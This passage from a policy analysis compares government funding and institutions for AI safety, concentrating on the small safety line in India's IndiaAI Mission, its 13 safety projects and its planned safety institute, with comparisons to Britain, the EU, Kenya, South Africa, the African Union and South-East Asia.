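The European Union's AI Office has much stronger powers than either. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which took effect in August 2025. According to Stanford HAI, the rules require risk assessments, disclosure and measures to reduce harm for models with "systemic risk". From August 2026, the Act as adopted also allows the Commission to demand documents, test a model itself or through experts, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.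 The office does much besides safety, so its total staff is a poor measure of its testing capacity. In 2025 it offered about €9 million for outside help with testing, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons and loss of control.

Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore run smaller bodies inside or alongside existing institutions. Canada committed C$50 million over five years and channels much of the research through CIFAR, a research charity in Toronto. Japan's institute is in a government agency that promotes information technology, and South Korea's is in a public electronics laboratory. Singapore gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which already had S$50 million for research on trustworthy technology. This arrangement saves money because the host already has offices, accountants and computers. It also makes the budgets nearly impossible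 to compare with Britain's, since the host may pay for much of what the institute uses.

South Korea has moved furthest of the four towards regulation. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks and report to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a negligible sum for a large developer.

China has no single equivalent. In February 2025 a group of universities and state-backed laboratories presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to the institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a network that mainly represents China abroad. Separately, companies have had to pass a security assessment since 2023 before offering generative AI services that could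 influence public opinion. A 2024 technical standard requires them to maintain at least 2,000 test questions and covers discrimination, privacy and political content that the state forbids. Companies pay for their own tests, so little of this work would appear in a government safety budget, and much of it would not count as safety work in other countries.

### Research grants and the Alignment Project

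Some institutes also fund outside research. The AI Security Institute says its grant funding totals more than £15 million. This includes a £5 million Challenge Fund for work on misuse and the protection of critical systems, which offers up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

The largest scheme is the Alignment Project, which Britain's institute launched in July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. It began with £15 million from a coalition that included the British and Canadian institutes, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences. The project offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and Amazon Web Services also offered computing time. By February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the fund had reached £27 million, and the institute had chosen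 60 projects in eight countries. Schmidt Sciences' share may already be counted in the total for private funders.

The project accepts applications from researchers outside Britain, including those in lower-income countries, which makes it more open than most of the private funders. Subject matter is probably a bigger barrier than location. A mathematician in Chennai who works on proving properties of learning systems has a reasonable case for a grant, while a team testing whether chatbots give safe advice in Marathi would struggle to show that its work counts as alignment research. An Indian recipient would also need clearance under the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act, which treats both foreign governments and American charities as foreign sources.

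The 60 projects are spread across eight countries, which suggests that the money is still concentrated, but it is unclear how many applications came from elsewhere. The institute could clarify this by publishing the number of applications and awards by country. A low success rate among African applicants would need a different remedy than an absence of African applicants.

### The international network

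Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In a ministerial answer to a question in the British parliament, Lloyd (2026) describes Britain's institute as the network's coordinator. Britain also has separate agreements with the American centre, Singapore's institute and others, and works "particularly closely" with its security partners on AI abilities that affect national security.

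Kenya was the network's only founding member from the global south, excluding Singapore, which is a rich country. Kenya had no institute at the time, so it did not need one to join. India was not a founding member. It announced an institute in January 2025, two months after the network was founded, and took no part in the network's joint tests up to July of that year.

The joint tests are a modest form of cooperation. In the second exercise, Singapore's institute coordinated tests in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. The participants agreed on common prompts, translated them, ran them on the same models and had speakers of each language check the automated grading. In a third exercise, Singapore led the work on agents that leak information or assist fraud, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. Dividing the work this way lets a member contribute people who know a language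 without running a large laboratory.

The test included Telugu, although most Telugu speakers live in two Indian states and India did not take part. A test run without India's health workers or police cannot cover much of what goes wrong there. Still, the inclusion of Telugu suggests that formal membership and linguistic coverage are separate problems.

The first two exercises used models with published weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with suitable computers can run such a model, so the members did not need a developer's permission. This kept the exercises simple, but they provide no evidence that Kenya or any other small member can get access to a closed model before its release.

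Members appear to pay for their own part in these tests, as the network has announced no common testing budget. This is probably harder for Kenya than for Britain or Singapore, because a government without paid testers has to take people from other work. At the network's founding meeting, the United States assigned $3.8 million through its aid agency, USAID, for work in partner countries that included safe and responsible AI. The Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025.

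### Does budget predict access?

If developers gave early access to their models only to well-funded institutes, poorer countries would have to find tens of millions of dollars or do without. Britain's record gives some support to the idea that funding affects access, since its institute has the largest known budget and works with several leading developers. Public money can also attract company resources. OpenAI and Anthropic are to provide up to £200 million in model credits for Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, in which the government is investing £100 million, according to HM Treasury. These credits are useful, but they do not provide early access to unreleased models.

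The American case is strong evidence against the claim that access to unreleased models depends on an institute's budget. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, although the British institute had several times the American one's budget. Singapore had designated an institute months earlier, with funding of the same order as the American one, but it did not take part in those tests. Canada's institute did not take part either, but it was too new for its absence to mean much.

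The British institute was already the best funded of its kind in April 2024, but this had not secured it early access to models. Politico reported that month that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had yet to give it their models before release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that the company's main relationship was with the American institute and that developers could not satisfy every country separately. ARC Evals, a nonprofit team smaller than either institute that later became METR, had already tested early versions of GPT-4 before the model's release in March 2023, when neither institute existed.

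Jurisdiction, technical reputation and security ties therefore seem to explain access better than budget does. These factors are hard to separate, since an institute with more money can hire better-known researchers, and Britain's close security relationship with the United States long predates its institute. The evidence is also skewed towards successes, because developers announce partnerships but rarely name the governments they turned down, and institutes have little reason to publicize a refusal. With so few cases, nobody can usefully estimate how an extra $10 million would affect a country's chances of gaining access.

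Governments can also use legal power over developers. The European Union can require a developer to open a model for testing, however small the EU's own testing budget, though it still needs staff who can test the model well. China can keep a service from its public until the provider has met its rules. Few smaller countries could credibly threaten to do the same, because a developer might prefer to stay out of a small market. Developers would find it harder to leave India, which has far more users.

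An institute without either influence or a large budget can begin with models whose weights are public. The AI Security Institute found that the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A team in Nairobi can therefore study fairly recent cyber abilities without a developer's cooperation. It could not study the newest closed models until their release, which seriously limits research on catastrophic misuse. Early access would also help a team test whether a released chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Kiswahili, but the team can start without it.

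## India's public spending on AI safety

The IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's main AI programme, sets aside ₹20.46 crore (about $2.2 million) for safety over five years, about 0.2% of its ₹10,371.92 crore outlay. The money funds the Mission's "Safe and Trusted AI" part, which covers research projects, testing tools, guidelines, and checklists for developers. Compute, the largest part, has ₹4,563.36 crore, about 223 times as much.

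The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which is responsible for the Mission, gave the full breakdown in *Steps to Develop Sovereign AI Capabilities* (2025), a written reply to parliament's upper house.

| Part of the Mission | ₹ crore over five years | Share of outlay |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre (building Indian AI models) | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
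| Startup financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills (fellowships and training) | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application development | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets platform | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

Safety is the smallest item in the Mission's budget. Overheads and contingencies have five times as much, and the datasets platform, the next smallest of the seven pillars, has almost ten times as much.

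The safety funding averages about ₹4.1 crore ($440,000) a year. Britain planned to give its AI Security Institute about 200 times that in 2025–26. Salaries are lower in India, so the same money can employ more people there than in Britain. If a researcher costs ₹20 lakh (₹2 million) a year, ₹4.1 crore would cover about 20 researchers and nothing else. Japan's institute had about 30 staff in 2025.

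The government does not seem to have revised the figure. The parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's report *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), presented on 30 March 2026, includes the same table twice, with ₹20.46 crore for safety both times. This is weaker evidence than the date suggests, because some of the ministry's testimony in the report is much older. One passage refers to 30 April 2025 as a future deadline.

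### Yearly budgets

The Mission has spent far less than its outlay allows. *India AI Mission*, an analysis by the Bengaluru think tank Takshashila Institution, gives the yearly figures. In 2024–25 the government spent ₹19.24 crore on the whole Mission, slightly less than the five-year sum for safety alone. It planned ₹2,000 crore for 2025–26 but cut this to ₹800 crore during the year. For 2026–27 it planned ₹1,000 crore.

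If the government spends the last two sums in full, total spending will reach about ₹1,819 crore by March 2027, or 17.5% of the outlay after three of the five financial years. To spend the rest on time, the Mission would have to spend about ₹4,280 crore in each of the two remaining years, more than four times the 2026–27 budget. It will probably spend much less than its outlay or run longer than planned.

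The yearly figures cover the whole Mission, so they do not show how much has gone to safety. A proportional share of the 2026–27 budget would be about ₹2 crore ($210,000), half the yearly average implied by the outlay. The actual amount could be higher, because a research grant takes less preparation than a large computing cluster, or lower if the projects have started slowly.

More is known about spending on compute. The committee's report says about ₹1,085 crore in computing subsidies had been "allocated" by early 2026, 53 times the five-year budget line for safety. The Takshashila Institution says over ₹1,100 crore was "disbursed". "Allocated" is more plausible, because the Mission's entire spending up to March 2026 was only about ₹819 crore, even on the revised estimate. Presumably the Mission has promised the subsidy and pays it as researchers and companies use their computing hours.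 According to Takshashila, over 85% of the subsidy went towards Indian generative AI models.

### The safety projects

IndiaAI, the body that carries out the Mission, has chosen 13 safety projects through two open calls. The first call had ten themes and drew over 2,000 responses, from which IndiaAI selected eight projects by December 2024. The second opened that month and drew over 400 proposals. Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) announced the five winners ten months later.

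| Call | Project | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| First | Removing learned data from generative models | IIT Jodhpur |
| First | Synthetic data to reduce bias | IIT Roorkee |
| First | Reducing bias in healthcare systems | NIT Raipur |
| First | Explainable and private AI for security | DIAT Pune, Mindgraph Technology |
| First | Privacy-preserving machine learning | IIT Delhi, IIIT Delhi, IIT Dharwad, Telecommunication Engineering Centre |
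| First | Nishpaksh, tools for assessing fairness | IIIT Delhi, Telecommunication Engineering Centre |
| First | ParakhAI, a toolkit for auditing algorithms | Civic Data Labs |
| First | Track-LLM, risk assessment for language models | Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham, Telecommunication Engineering Centre |
| Second | Saakshya, deepfake detection | IIT Jodhpur, IIT Madras |
| Second | AI Vishleshak, detection of deepfakes and forged signatures | IIT Mandi, Himachal Pradesh's forensic service |
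| Second | Real-time detection of cloned voices | IIT Kharagpur |
| Second | Gender bias in language models for agriculture | Digital Futures Lab, Karya |
| Second | Anvil, security testing of generative AI | Globals ITES, IIIT Dharwad |

Fewer than 0.4% of the responses to the first call led to a project, as did about 1.2% of the proposals to the second. An expression of interest takes less work than a full grant application, so many of the 2,000 responses may not have described a project that was ready to start. Even so, the programme isn't small for lack of interested Indian groups.

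IIT Jodhpur's first project concerns machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model so that it behaves roughly as if it had never been trained on certain data. A developer might use it after discovering that a hospital's patient records were in the training data. Deleting the records does not remove what the model has already learned from them, and retraining a large model is expensive. Researchers elsewhere use similar methods to remove dangerous knowledge from models, though the Indian project's title does not mention that use.

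Several of the projects build tools for checking other people's systems. Nishpaksh assesses a model's fairness, such as whether it treats comparable groups of people alike. ParakhAI is an open-source toolkit for "participatory" audits, which involve people other than the developer. Anvil is for penetration testing, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. These tools come closest to the permanent testing capacity that institutes in richer countries have, but they still require trained users.

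For the gender-bias project, Digital Futures Lab and Karya are to develop a benchmark for language models that give farming advice. They are also to promote fair conditions for the data workers. They plan to release the results as digital public goods, which others can use freely. The benchmark might test whether a woman asking about a tractor loan gets the same answer as a man. A foreign laboratory would be unlikely to write such a test, and any Indian state with a farming chatbot could use it.

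Three of the five projects in the second round detect deepfakes. IIT Kharagpur's system is meant to recognise a cloned voice in real time, which could help during a fraudulent call. AI Vishleshak is partnered with a state forensic service, so investigators should be able to tell the researchers what evidence they need. The round also invited projects on watermarking, which marks AI-made content so that software can identify it later. None of the five winners has watermarking as its stated purpose, although India's binding rules on labelling deepfakes took effect only four months after the announcement.

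Almost all the projects address everyday harm from systems in use. This fits MeitY's stated approach, which is to judge any technology by "user harm or derived user harm". None of the 13 titles refers to biological weapons or to loss of human control. A count limited to severe risks from frontier models could include Anvil and perhaps machine unlearning, but almost nothing else in this budget line.

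The official announcements do not give the size of any grant. If the 13 projects shared the whole ₹20.46 crore equally, each would receive ₹1.57 crore, or about $170,000. The true average is probably lower because the same pillar also funds other work. The announcements do not report results either. Members of parliament asked about progress on several of the first projects in March 2025, but the minutes record only their questions. A year later, the committee's report still described the first eight as being built.

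### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

In December 2024, Derek O'Brien, a member of the upper house, asked whether the planned safety institute would advise rather than regulate. The minister's reply, in MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), described a consultation on the institute's scope but did not answer the question. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics and IT minister, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025.

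*India Takes the Lead* (IndiaAI, 2025) describes the institute's hub-and-spoke design. The IndiaAI Mission sets up and houses the central hub, while universities, research bodies and companies join as spokes and take up projects under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar. The institute is supposed to conduct research that uses Indian data and suits the country's social and linguistic diversity.

Funding projects at existing institutions is an inexpensive way to begin. IIT Madras already has laboratories and students, and IIT Kharagpur has a specialist in cloned voices, so the government does not have to recruit one. The approach also spreads experience across the country, since the 13 projects involve 19 organisations. But project teams cannot easily do what Britain's institute does. If a developer offered access to a new model for two weeks before its release, someone would have to sign the agreement,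 protect the findings and take people off other work at once. A professor with a three-year project on bias in healthcare is poorly placed to do that, so the hub needs its own permanent testers.

The institute's intended role is advisory. India's national AI governance guidelines task it with conducting research, drafting standards, developing tests and benchmarks, working with foreign counterparts and providing technical guidance to regulators and industry. They do not give it power to inspect a model or fine a company. The British and American institutes also lack these powers.

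Official documents are inconsistent about whether the institute exists. The parliamentary committee's report lists its launch among the Mission's achievements but elsewhere describes it as "being set up". One passage uses both "has been launched" and "will be set up" within two sentences. More recent evidence suggests that the institute is still being set up. On 29 July 2026, Jitin Prasada, the junior minister for electronics and IT, told the lower house in a written reply that it "is being established", according to ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026). Two months later, the title of a Hindustan Times opinion article, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), implied that the country still lacked one.

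The government most likely launched the institute as an initiative in early 2025 and had not finished setting it up as an organisation 18 months later. Accounts that treat it as complete probably rely on the earlier announcements. In March 2025 members of parliament referred to the themes of the second call as the institute's own "safety projects", so the institute and the projects may be the same thing for some purposes.

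Neither the original announcement nor ANI's account of the July reply gives the institute's budget or staff numbers. ANI's account includes exact figures for other parts of the Mission, such as 686 fellowships and 543 approved data laboratories. Because the institute comes under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar, its money presumably comes from the same ₹20.46 crore as the projects. Hiring permanent testers would then leave less for university grants unless the government adds money. The 13 projects are the only identifiable output so far, and IndiaAI had selected eight of them before it announced the institute.

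### Safety spending outside the Mission's safety line

Other parts of the Indian government spend money on reducing harm from AI. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary of the guidelines, names several, including the national computer emergency team (CERT-In), the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, the Data Protection Board and the regulators of banking, securities and insurance. The summary gives no figures for their spending on AI, and most of their work has little to do with AI.

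The parliamentary committee's report describes some of this work, and the examples show why a total would be hard to calculate. In December 2024 the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, set up a committee to develop a framework for the responsible use of AI in finance. This is AI safety in the wide sense because it concerns harm that the banks' own systems might cause. The Reserve Bank's innovation arm also built a machine learning tool to find "mule" accounts, through which fraudsters move stolen money. The tool protects the public from crime, but it should not count as AI safety because it would be just as useful if no criminal had ever used AI.

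Other cases fall between the two. The Home Ministry is planning a bank of digital fingerprints of child sexual abuse material and of intimate images shared without consent. Social media companies could use it to block known images when people try to upload them. The bank would cover both photographs and AI-generated images, and no published figure separates their costs.

Some of the Mission's other money may also support safety. University researchers can apply for its subsidised computing, and testing a language model requires the same processors as building one. The Guidelines recommend giving safety testers access to computing and evaluation data. If 85% of the subsidy went to building Indian models, about ₹163 crore remained for everything else, eight times the safety budget line. It is unknown how much of that went to testing. The developers of the Indian models presumably test them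 too, but they do not report that cost separately.

The Department of Science and Technology has much larger research funds. It is supporting BharatGen, an IIT Bombay-led project to build a multilingual Indian model, with ₹235.16 crore, more than 11 times the safety budget line. The technology hub leading BharatGen is part of a programme that also includes a cybersecurity hub at IIT Kanpur, which has developed tools to detect malicious software. According to Takshashila, the department's Research, Development and Innovation scheme has a budget of ₹20,000 crore for 2026–27 and covers AI among other subjects. The scheme's fund managers offer cheap loans to private companies or sometimes buy shares in startups. These terms suit a company that sells deepfake detectors but not a university group that gives its test questions away. The National Research Foundation, which has ₹2,000 crore for the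 year, is a more natural source of funding for such a group because it makes grants.

India therefore spends more than ₹4.1 crore a year on AI safety, possibly several times more. But a comparison with Britain that included India's cybercrime and banking work would have to include Britain's too, and the gap would remain large.

### The Governance Guidelines and the parliamentary committee

A committee appointed by MeitY in July 2025 drafted the India AI Governance Guidelines, which the government released on 5 November 2025. One of their seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", is that, other things being equal, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint". Another calls for systems that can detect anomalies and give early warning of harm.

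The drafters thought existing laws could deal with many of the risks. They recommended targeted amendments to fill gaps, for example on who is liable when a developer, a business customer and a user have each contributed to a harm. Most of the safety measures they proposed for companies are voluntary. The main exception is mandatory human oversight in sensitive and critical sectors, where loss of control would do the most damage.

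The Guidelines propose a governance group to coordinate policy across ministries, an expert committee to advise it, and "adequate resources" for the Safety Institute, but do not specify an amount. The Mission's original division of money could not account for the institute's needs, because the government approved it ten months before announcing the institute.

The action plan divides the work into three periods. In the short term, the government is to set up the new bodies, develop a method of assessing risks specific to India and prepare for a national database of AI incidents. The medium term covers common standards, a working database and trials in which companies test new systems under a regulator's supervision. New laws for emerging risks come last. The drawback of this order is that officials will have to design the risk assessment before they have the incident reports that would show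 which harms are common. Under the Guidelines, the assessment is supposed to be based on "empirical evidence of real-world harms".

The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, which has members from both houses of parliament, began taking evidence in January 2025. Its report includes the budget table, but none of its 29 numbered paragraphs of observations and recommendations recommends more money for safety.

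The committee's most important recommendation on harm was that the government explore comprehensive legislation against the misuse of AI, as several countries already had strict and binding laws. It also urged the government to consider age limits for certain platforms, wanted the ministry to speed up the draft rules on deepfakes, and hoped that parliament would soon pass a Digital India Act to replace the Information Technology Act of 2000. The committee went further than the Guidelines, which rely on existing law and amendments to it.

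The committee repeated MeitY's description of the Safety Institute and asked for details of the ministry's work to protect citizens. It asked similar questions about many other programmes. It was more specific about expanding AI, recommending school scholarships, university fellowships, data centres and AI laboratories throughout the country. By March 2026, it could reasonably also have asked what the eight projects had cost and produced, and when the institute would have a director.

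The government has since moved slowly towards regulation. On 8 October 2026 Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on regulating AI within a month, covering safety, deepfakes and harm to users, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). The paper had not appeared by 6 December. The ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Rapid change is a good reason to revise a consultation paper and to employ people who can tell the ministry what the new models do.

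### Adoption and compute first, or a stronger institute

The government's first argument for its priorities is that India should not depend on other countries for AI. MeitY told the committee that a few countries increasingly control AI models and computing infrastructure, and that India should avoid becoming a passive consumer of AI developed elsewhere. On this view, a country that cannot train or run its own models will have little influence over how AI is made safe. Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, made the related argument at a United Nations meeting in Geneva in July 2026 that the global south must close its gaps in capacity before it can take a meaningful part in AI governance, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026).

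Ministers also point to the harm of using too little AI. MeitY argued that AI could widen access to healthcare, education and financial services, which many Indians lack. A farmer with no agricultural adviser nearby may benefit from an imperfect chatbot, and a safety rule that keeps it off the market would harm that farmer. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top official, wants guardrails that AI platforms must follow, but does not want regulation to stifle innovation (IANS, *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus*, 2026).

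The Mission has exceeded its original target of 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models. By early 2026, researchers and companies could use more than 38,000 at under ₹65 an hour, compared with over ₹200 elsewhere in the world, by the government's figures. At ₹65, one crore buys about 150,000 hours on a single GPU. GPUs are more expensive than most safety research, so the compute budget would be far larger than the safety budget even if the government cared equally about both. The ratio of 223 to one is therefore a poor measure of priorities. It is more informative to compare the safety budget with the work that the government expects from it.

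Critics of the government's priorities want India to be able to judge AI systems for itself. The October article in Hindustan Times warned that if India waits, "others will define what AI safety means for the developing world". Business Standard's column *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026) treats frontier AI as a risk to how whole institutions operate and argues for stronger evaluation and oversight. Industry experts in Rediff's *Why India Needs A Unique AI Safety Framework* (2026) want a framework that combines voluntary and binding measures and addresses problems such as deepfakes and cyberattacks, instead of copying the American or European model.

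The most concrete criticism is that India lacks its own benchmarks, which Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, raised in Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). His institute has a project from each of the Mission's two rounds, so the criticism comes from inside the programme. This gap is also the hardest to fill with foreign help, because evaluators abroad are unlikely to check whether a model gives sound advice in Bhojpuri about a crop disease. In the same article, the Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, called for wider consultation on AI safety rules. India would have more to contribute to such talks if it had its own test results.

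Doubling the five-year safety budget would cost another ₹20.46 crore, less than half of one per cent of the compute budget. In 2025–26 alone, the government cut the Mission's planned budget by ₹1,200 crore, about 59 times the five-year safety budget. With that money, it could have paid for a much larger institute that year without giving up any processors it was going to buy. At the present scale of spending, India therefore does not have to put compute before safety, though the argument for doing so would be stronger against a proposal for an institute as large as Britain's.

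The same underspending also weakens the critics' case. The ministry used very little of its budget in the Mission's first two years. It may be short of staff or slow to approve contracts, in which case a larger safety budget could also go unspent. IndiaAI took ten months to choose five projects. An institute needs a director, permanent posts and authority to sign agreements with developers before it can make good use of more money. A ministerial order creating 20 posts might achieve more in the first year than another ₹100 crore for grants.

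An adoption-first strategy is easiest to defend if someone tracks the harm, so that the government can slow down where a system does badly. For example, a state might introduce a chatbot for pregnant women and withdraw it after it misses a series of emergencies. Without an incident database or regular testing, the state health department would learn of those failures from newspapers or lawsuits, if at all. The government's strategy therefore needs a modest amount of safety infrastructure from the start of adoption, but the Guidelines' action plan leaves the working database until the medium term.

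## Safety capacity in other lower-income and middle-income countries

India's government has a budget line for AI safety, but few other governments in the global south have published one. Emerging economies adopted more than half of the world's new national AI strategies in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, but its data cover only what governments intend to do. Universities and nonprofits do most of the safety work in these countries, and British, Canadian and American funders provide much of the money.

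### Five countries

Kenya is the most active of the five in AI diplomacy. It belongs to the international network of safety institutes and has a special envoy on technology, Philip Thigo. On 30 June 2026 the cabinet set up a standing committee on AI to steer the national strategy, coordinate policy and put safeguards in place, according to *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. The committee can decide who should test AI systems, but another body would have to do the testing.

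The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* puts the cost of the strategy at about $1.2 billion, slightly more than the IndiaAI Mission's outlay. No published figure shows how much of this planned spending would go to safety. Most funding for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign grants and multinational companies, according to the International Science Council (2026). Kenya has no dedicated AI law and relies on its Data Protection Act of 2019, which could help someone whose medical records leaked from a chatbot but probably wouldn't cover harm from following the chatbot's bad advice.

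In September 2026, Kenyan officials and academics met at Daystar University to discuss the findings of the *International AI Safety Report* (Kimaiyo, 2026, *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*). A week later, Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) traced the initiative's momentum to talks between President Ruto and President Macron of France at a summit in Nairobi. Later that month, Kenya signed a declaration with Anthropic on responsible AI and research, days after the company had named the country in a threat report (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*). The declaration could be the most useful of the three developments if it gives Kenyan researchers early access to models, but Kenya would still need people to test them.

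South Africa was still developing its national strategy when Stanford HAI compiled its report. The country's main safety body, the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, opened at the University of Cape Town on 28 September 2025 (Julius, 2025, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*). The university runs it with the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation with a team of 13. The UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa* lists the Hub's planned work, including tools for detecting risks in several African languages and training for students and policymakers. Britain and Canada fund the Hub, but neither country's announcement gives the size of the grant.

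The Hub's first big project concerns harm to women and girls. Its researchers meet community organisations to draw up categories of harm and a register of cases, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). The register depends on people recognising that AI was involved in what happened to them, which may be a problem in South Africa. The Global Center added questions on AI to a national survey of 3,095 people and found that about two-thirds had a very limited understanding of the term "AI". Someone refused a loan by an automated system would be unlikely to report it as an AI incident, so the register will probably need community workers who can ask the right questions.

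Nigeria has a national AI strategy but no visible budget for safety. Researchers supported by British and Canadian aid contributed to the strategy and to those of Ghana, Kenya, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. Aid can help a government write a strategy fairly cheaply, but paying testers every year afterwards is harder, and a donor may not want to do it indefinitely.

The Brazilian government's 2024 AI plan proposed spending about R$23 billion over four years, including about R$103 million (roughly $20 million) for regulation and governance. That is about 0.4% of the total, twice the share that India gives to safety, although governance includes much besides safety. Malaysia opened a National AI Office in December 2024 with initial funding of RM10 million (about $2.2 million), roughly what India has budgeted for safety over five years. The office also promotes AI use, so only part of its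 funding can count as safety spending.

### The African Union and the Africa AI Fund

The African Union adopted a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. It aims to increase the benefits of AI, build skills, reduce risks and attract investment, with a focus on farming, healthcare, education and climate adaptation. The Union's development agency is helping to turn the strategy into national policies and receives British and Canadian aid for its work on AI.

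At a summit in Kigali, Rwanda, on 4 April 2025, 52 countries signed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. The declaration proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund that would combine public, private and philanthropic capital, according to ITWeb Africa's *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund*. The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, described "ambitions to raise" the money, which is more accurate than some later accounts that treat it as a pledge.

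Nine months later the fund was still mostly a plan, according to News Ghana's *Africa's US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026), which mentions no payment into it. The declaration had no binding formula for contributions and no public timetable, and it did not settle how governments, development banks and private investors would divide the cost. The council meant to oversee the fund had missed two dates for naming its members. A Moroccan official was somewhat reassured that someone had at least costed the fund.

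Many of the governments that signed would struggle to contribute. Public debt in Africa averaged 66% of GDP in 2024, and more than 20 countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it. About 600 million Africans lack reliable electricity, which limits the use of AI and the case for spending on it. The East African Community has also committed its members to a regional AI fund, which would depend on some of the same treasuries and investors.

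None of the published accounts of the Africa AI Fund mentions a share for safety. Its declared purposes are mainly computing infrastructure, startups and research. If the fund raised $60 billion and gave safety the same 0.2% as the IndiaAI Mission does, safety would receive $120 million. If the fund succeeds, African governments could therefore secure a large amount for testing by writing a small percentage into its rules now, before any contributor has a stake in how the money is divided.

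Two smaller African bodies have appeared since, both too new to judge. Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre* reports that Eswatini opened an AI standards centre in October 2026, partly to reduce African businesses' dependence on outside assessments. Njaaga's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* reports that a new Africa Public Interest AI Council is to advise governments on public participation, local languages and risks to democracy.

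### South-East Asia

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a voluntary guide to AI governance and ethics for companies and governments in 2024. As ASEAN's chair in 2025, Malaysia promoted a regional AI safety network. Pooling the work makes sense because members' resources are so unequal. Singapore already has a well-funded institute, while Laos and Cambodia could not easily pay for even a small testing laboratory.

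So far Singapore has organised much of the practical cooperation. In late 2024 its digital regulator ran an exercise in which people from nine Asian countries, including Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, tried to draw culturally biased answers from four language models. Such an exercise costs the poorer countries little and teaches participants how to probe a model, although their employers at home may have no use for the skill.

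Indonesia also belongs to the Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network, along with India, Rwanda, South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Uganda. The Global Center provides the network's secretariat, and a German aid agency takes part. Members held a closed meeting on infrastructure, regulation and safety at the New Delhi summit. The network lets officials compare policies but does not test AI systems.

### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

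Five organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. The founders were Digital Futures Lab, the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, Brazil's ITS Rio and the International Innovation Corps. The network's 15 members include Derechos Digitales, a digital-rights group with roots in Chile; Malaysia's Khazanah Research Institute; and Cognizant AI Lab, which belongs to an American technology company.

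Urvashi Aneja, who runs Digital Futures Lab, argued at the launch that many countries in the Global South are unlikely to have safety institutes soon. In her view, civil-society groups can fill some of the gap because they work close to the people who use AI and notice risks that a laboratory would miss. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records an example from Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Language Hub. A farming assistant that speaks to women in a man's voice could increase the risk of domestic violence in places with high gender inequality, and checking the accuracy of its farming advice would not reveal this.

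The network announced five projects for its first year:

- benchmarks for AI in several languages, with the Collective Intelligence Project and Karya
- categories of gender-related harm, as a basis for an incident database
- guidelines for governments that buy AI systems
- methods of evaluation, starting with effects on jobs
- tests of whether language models meet the needs of doctors and other health workers.

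The guidelines for buyers may matter most, because a health ministry can refuse to buy a faulty chatbot, while a civil-society group has no power to make the developer fix it. Amir Banifatemi of Cognizant complained at the launch that companies face no penalty for being unsafe.

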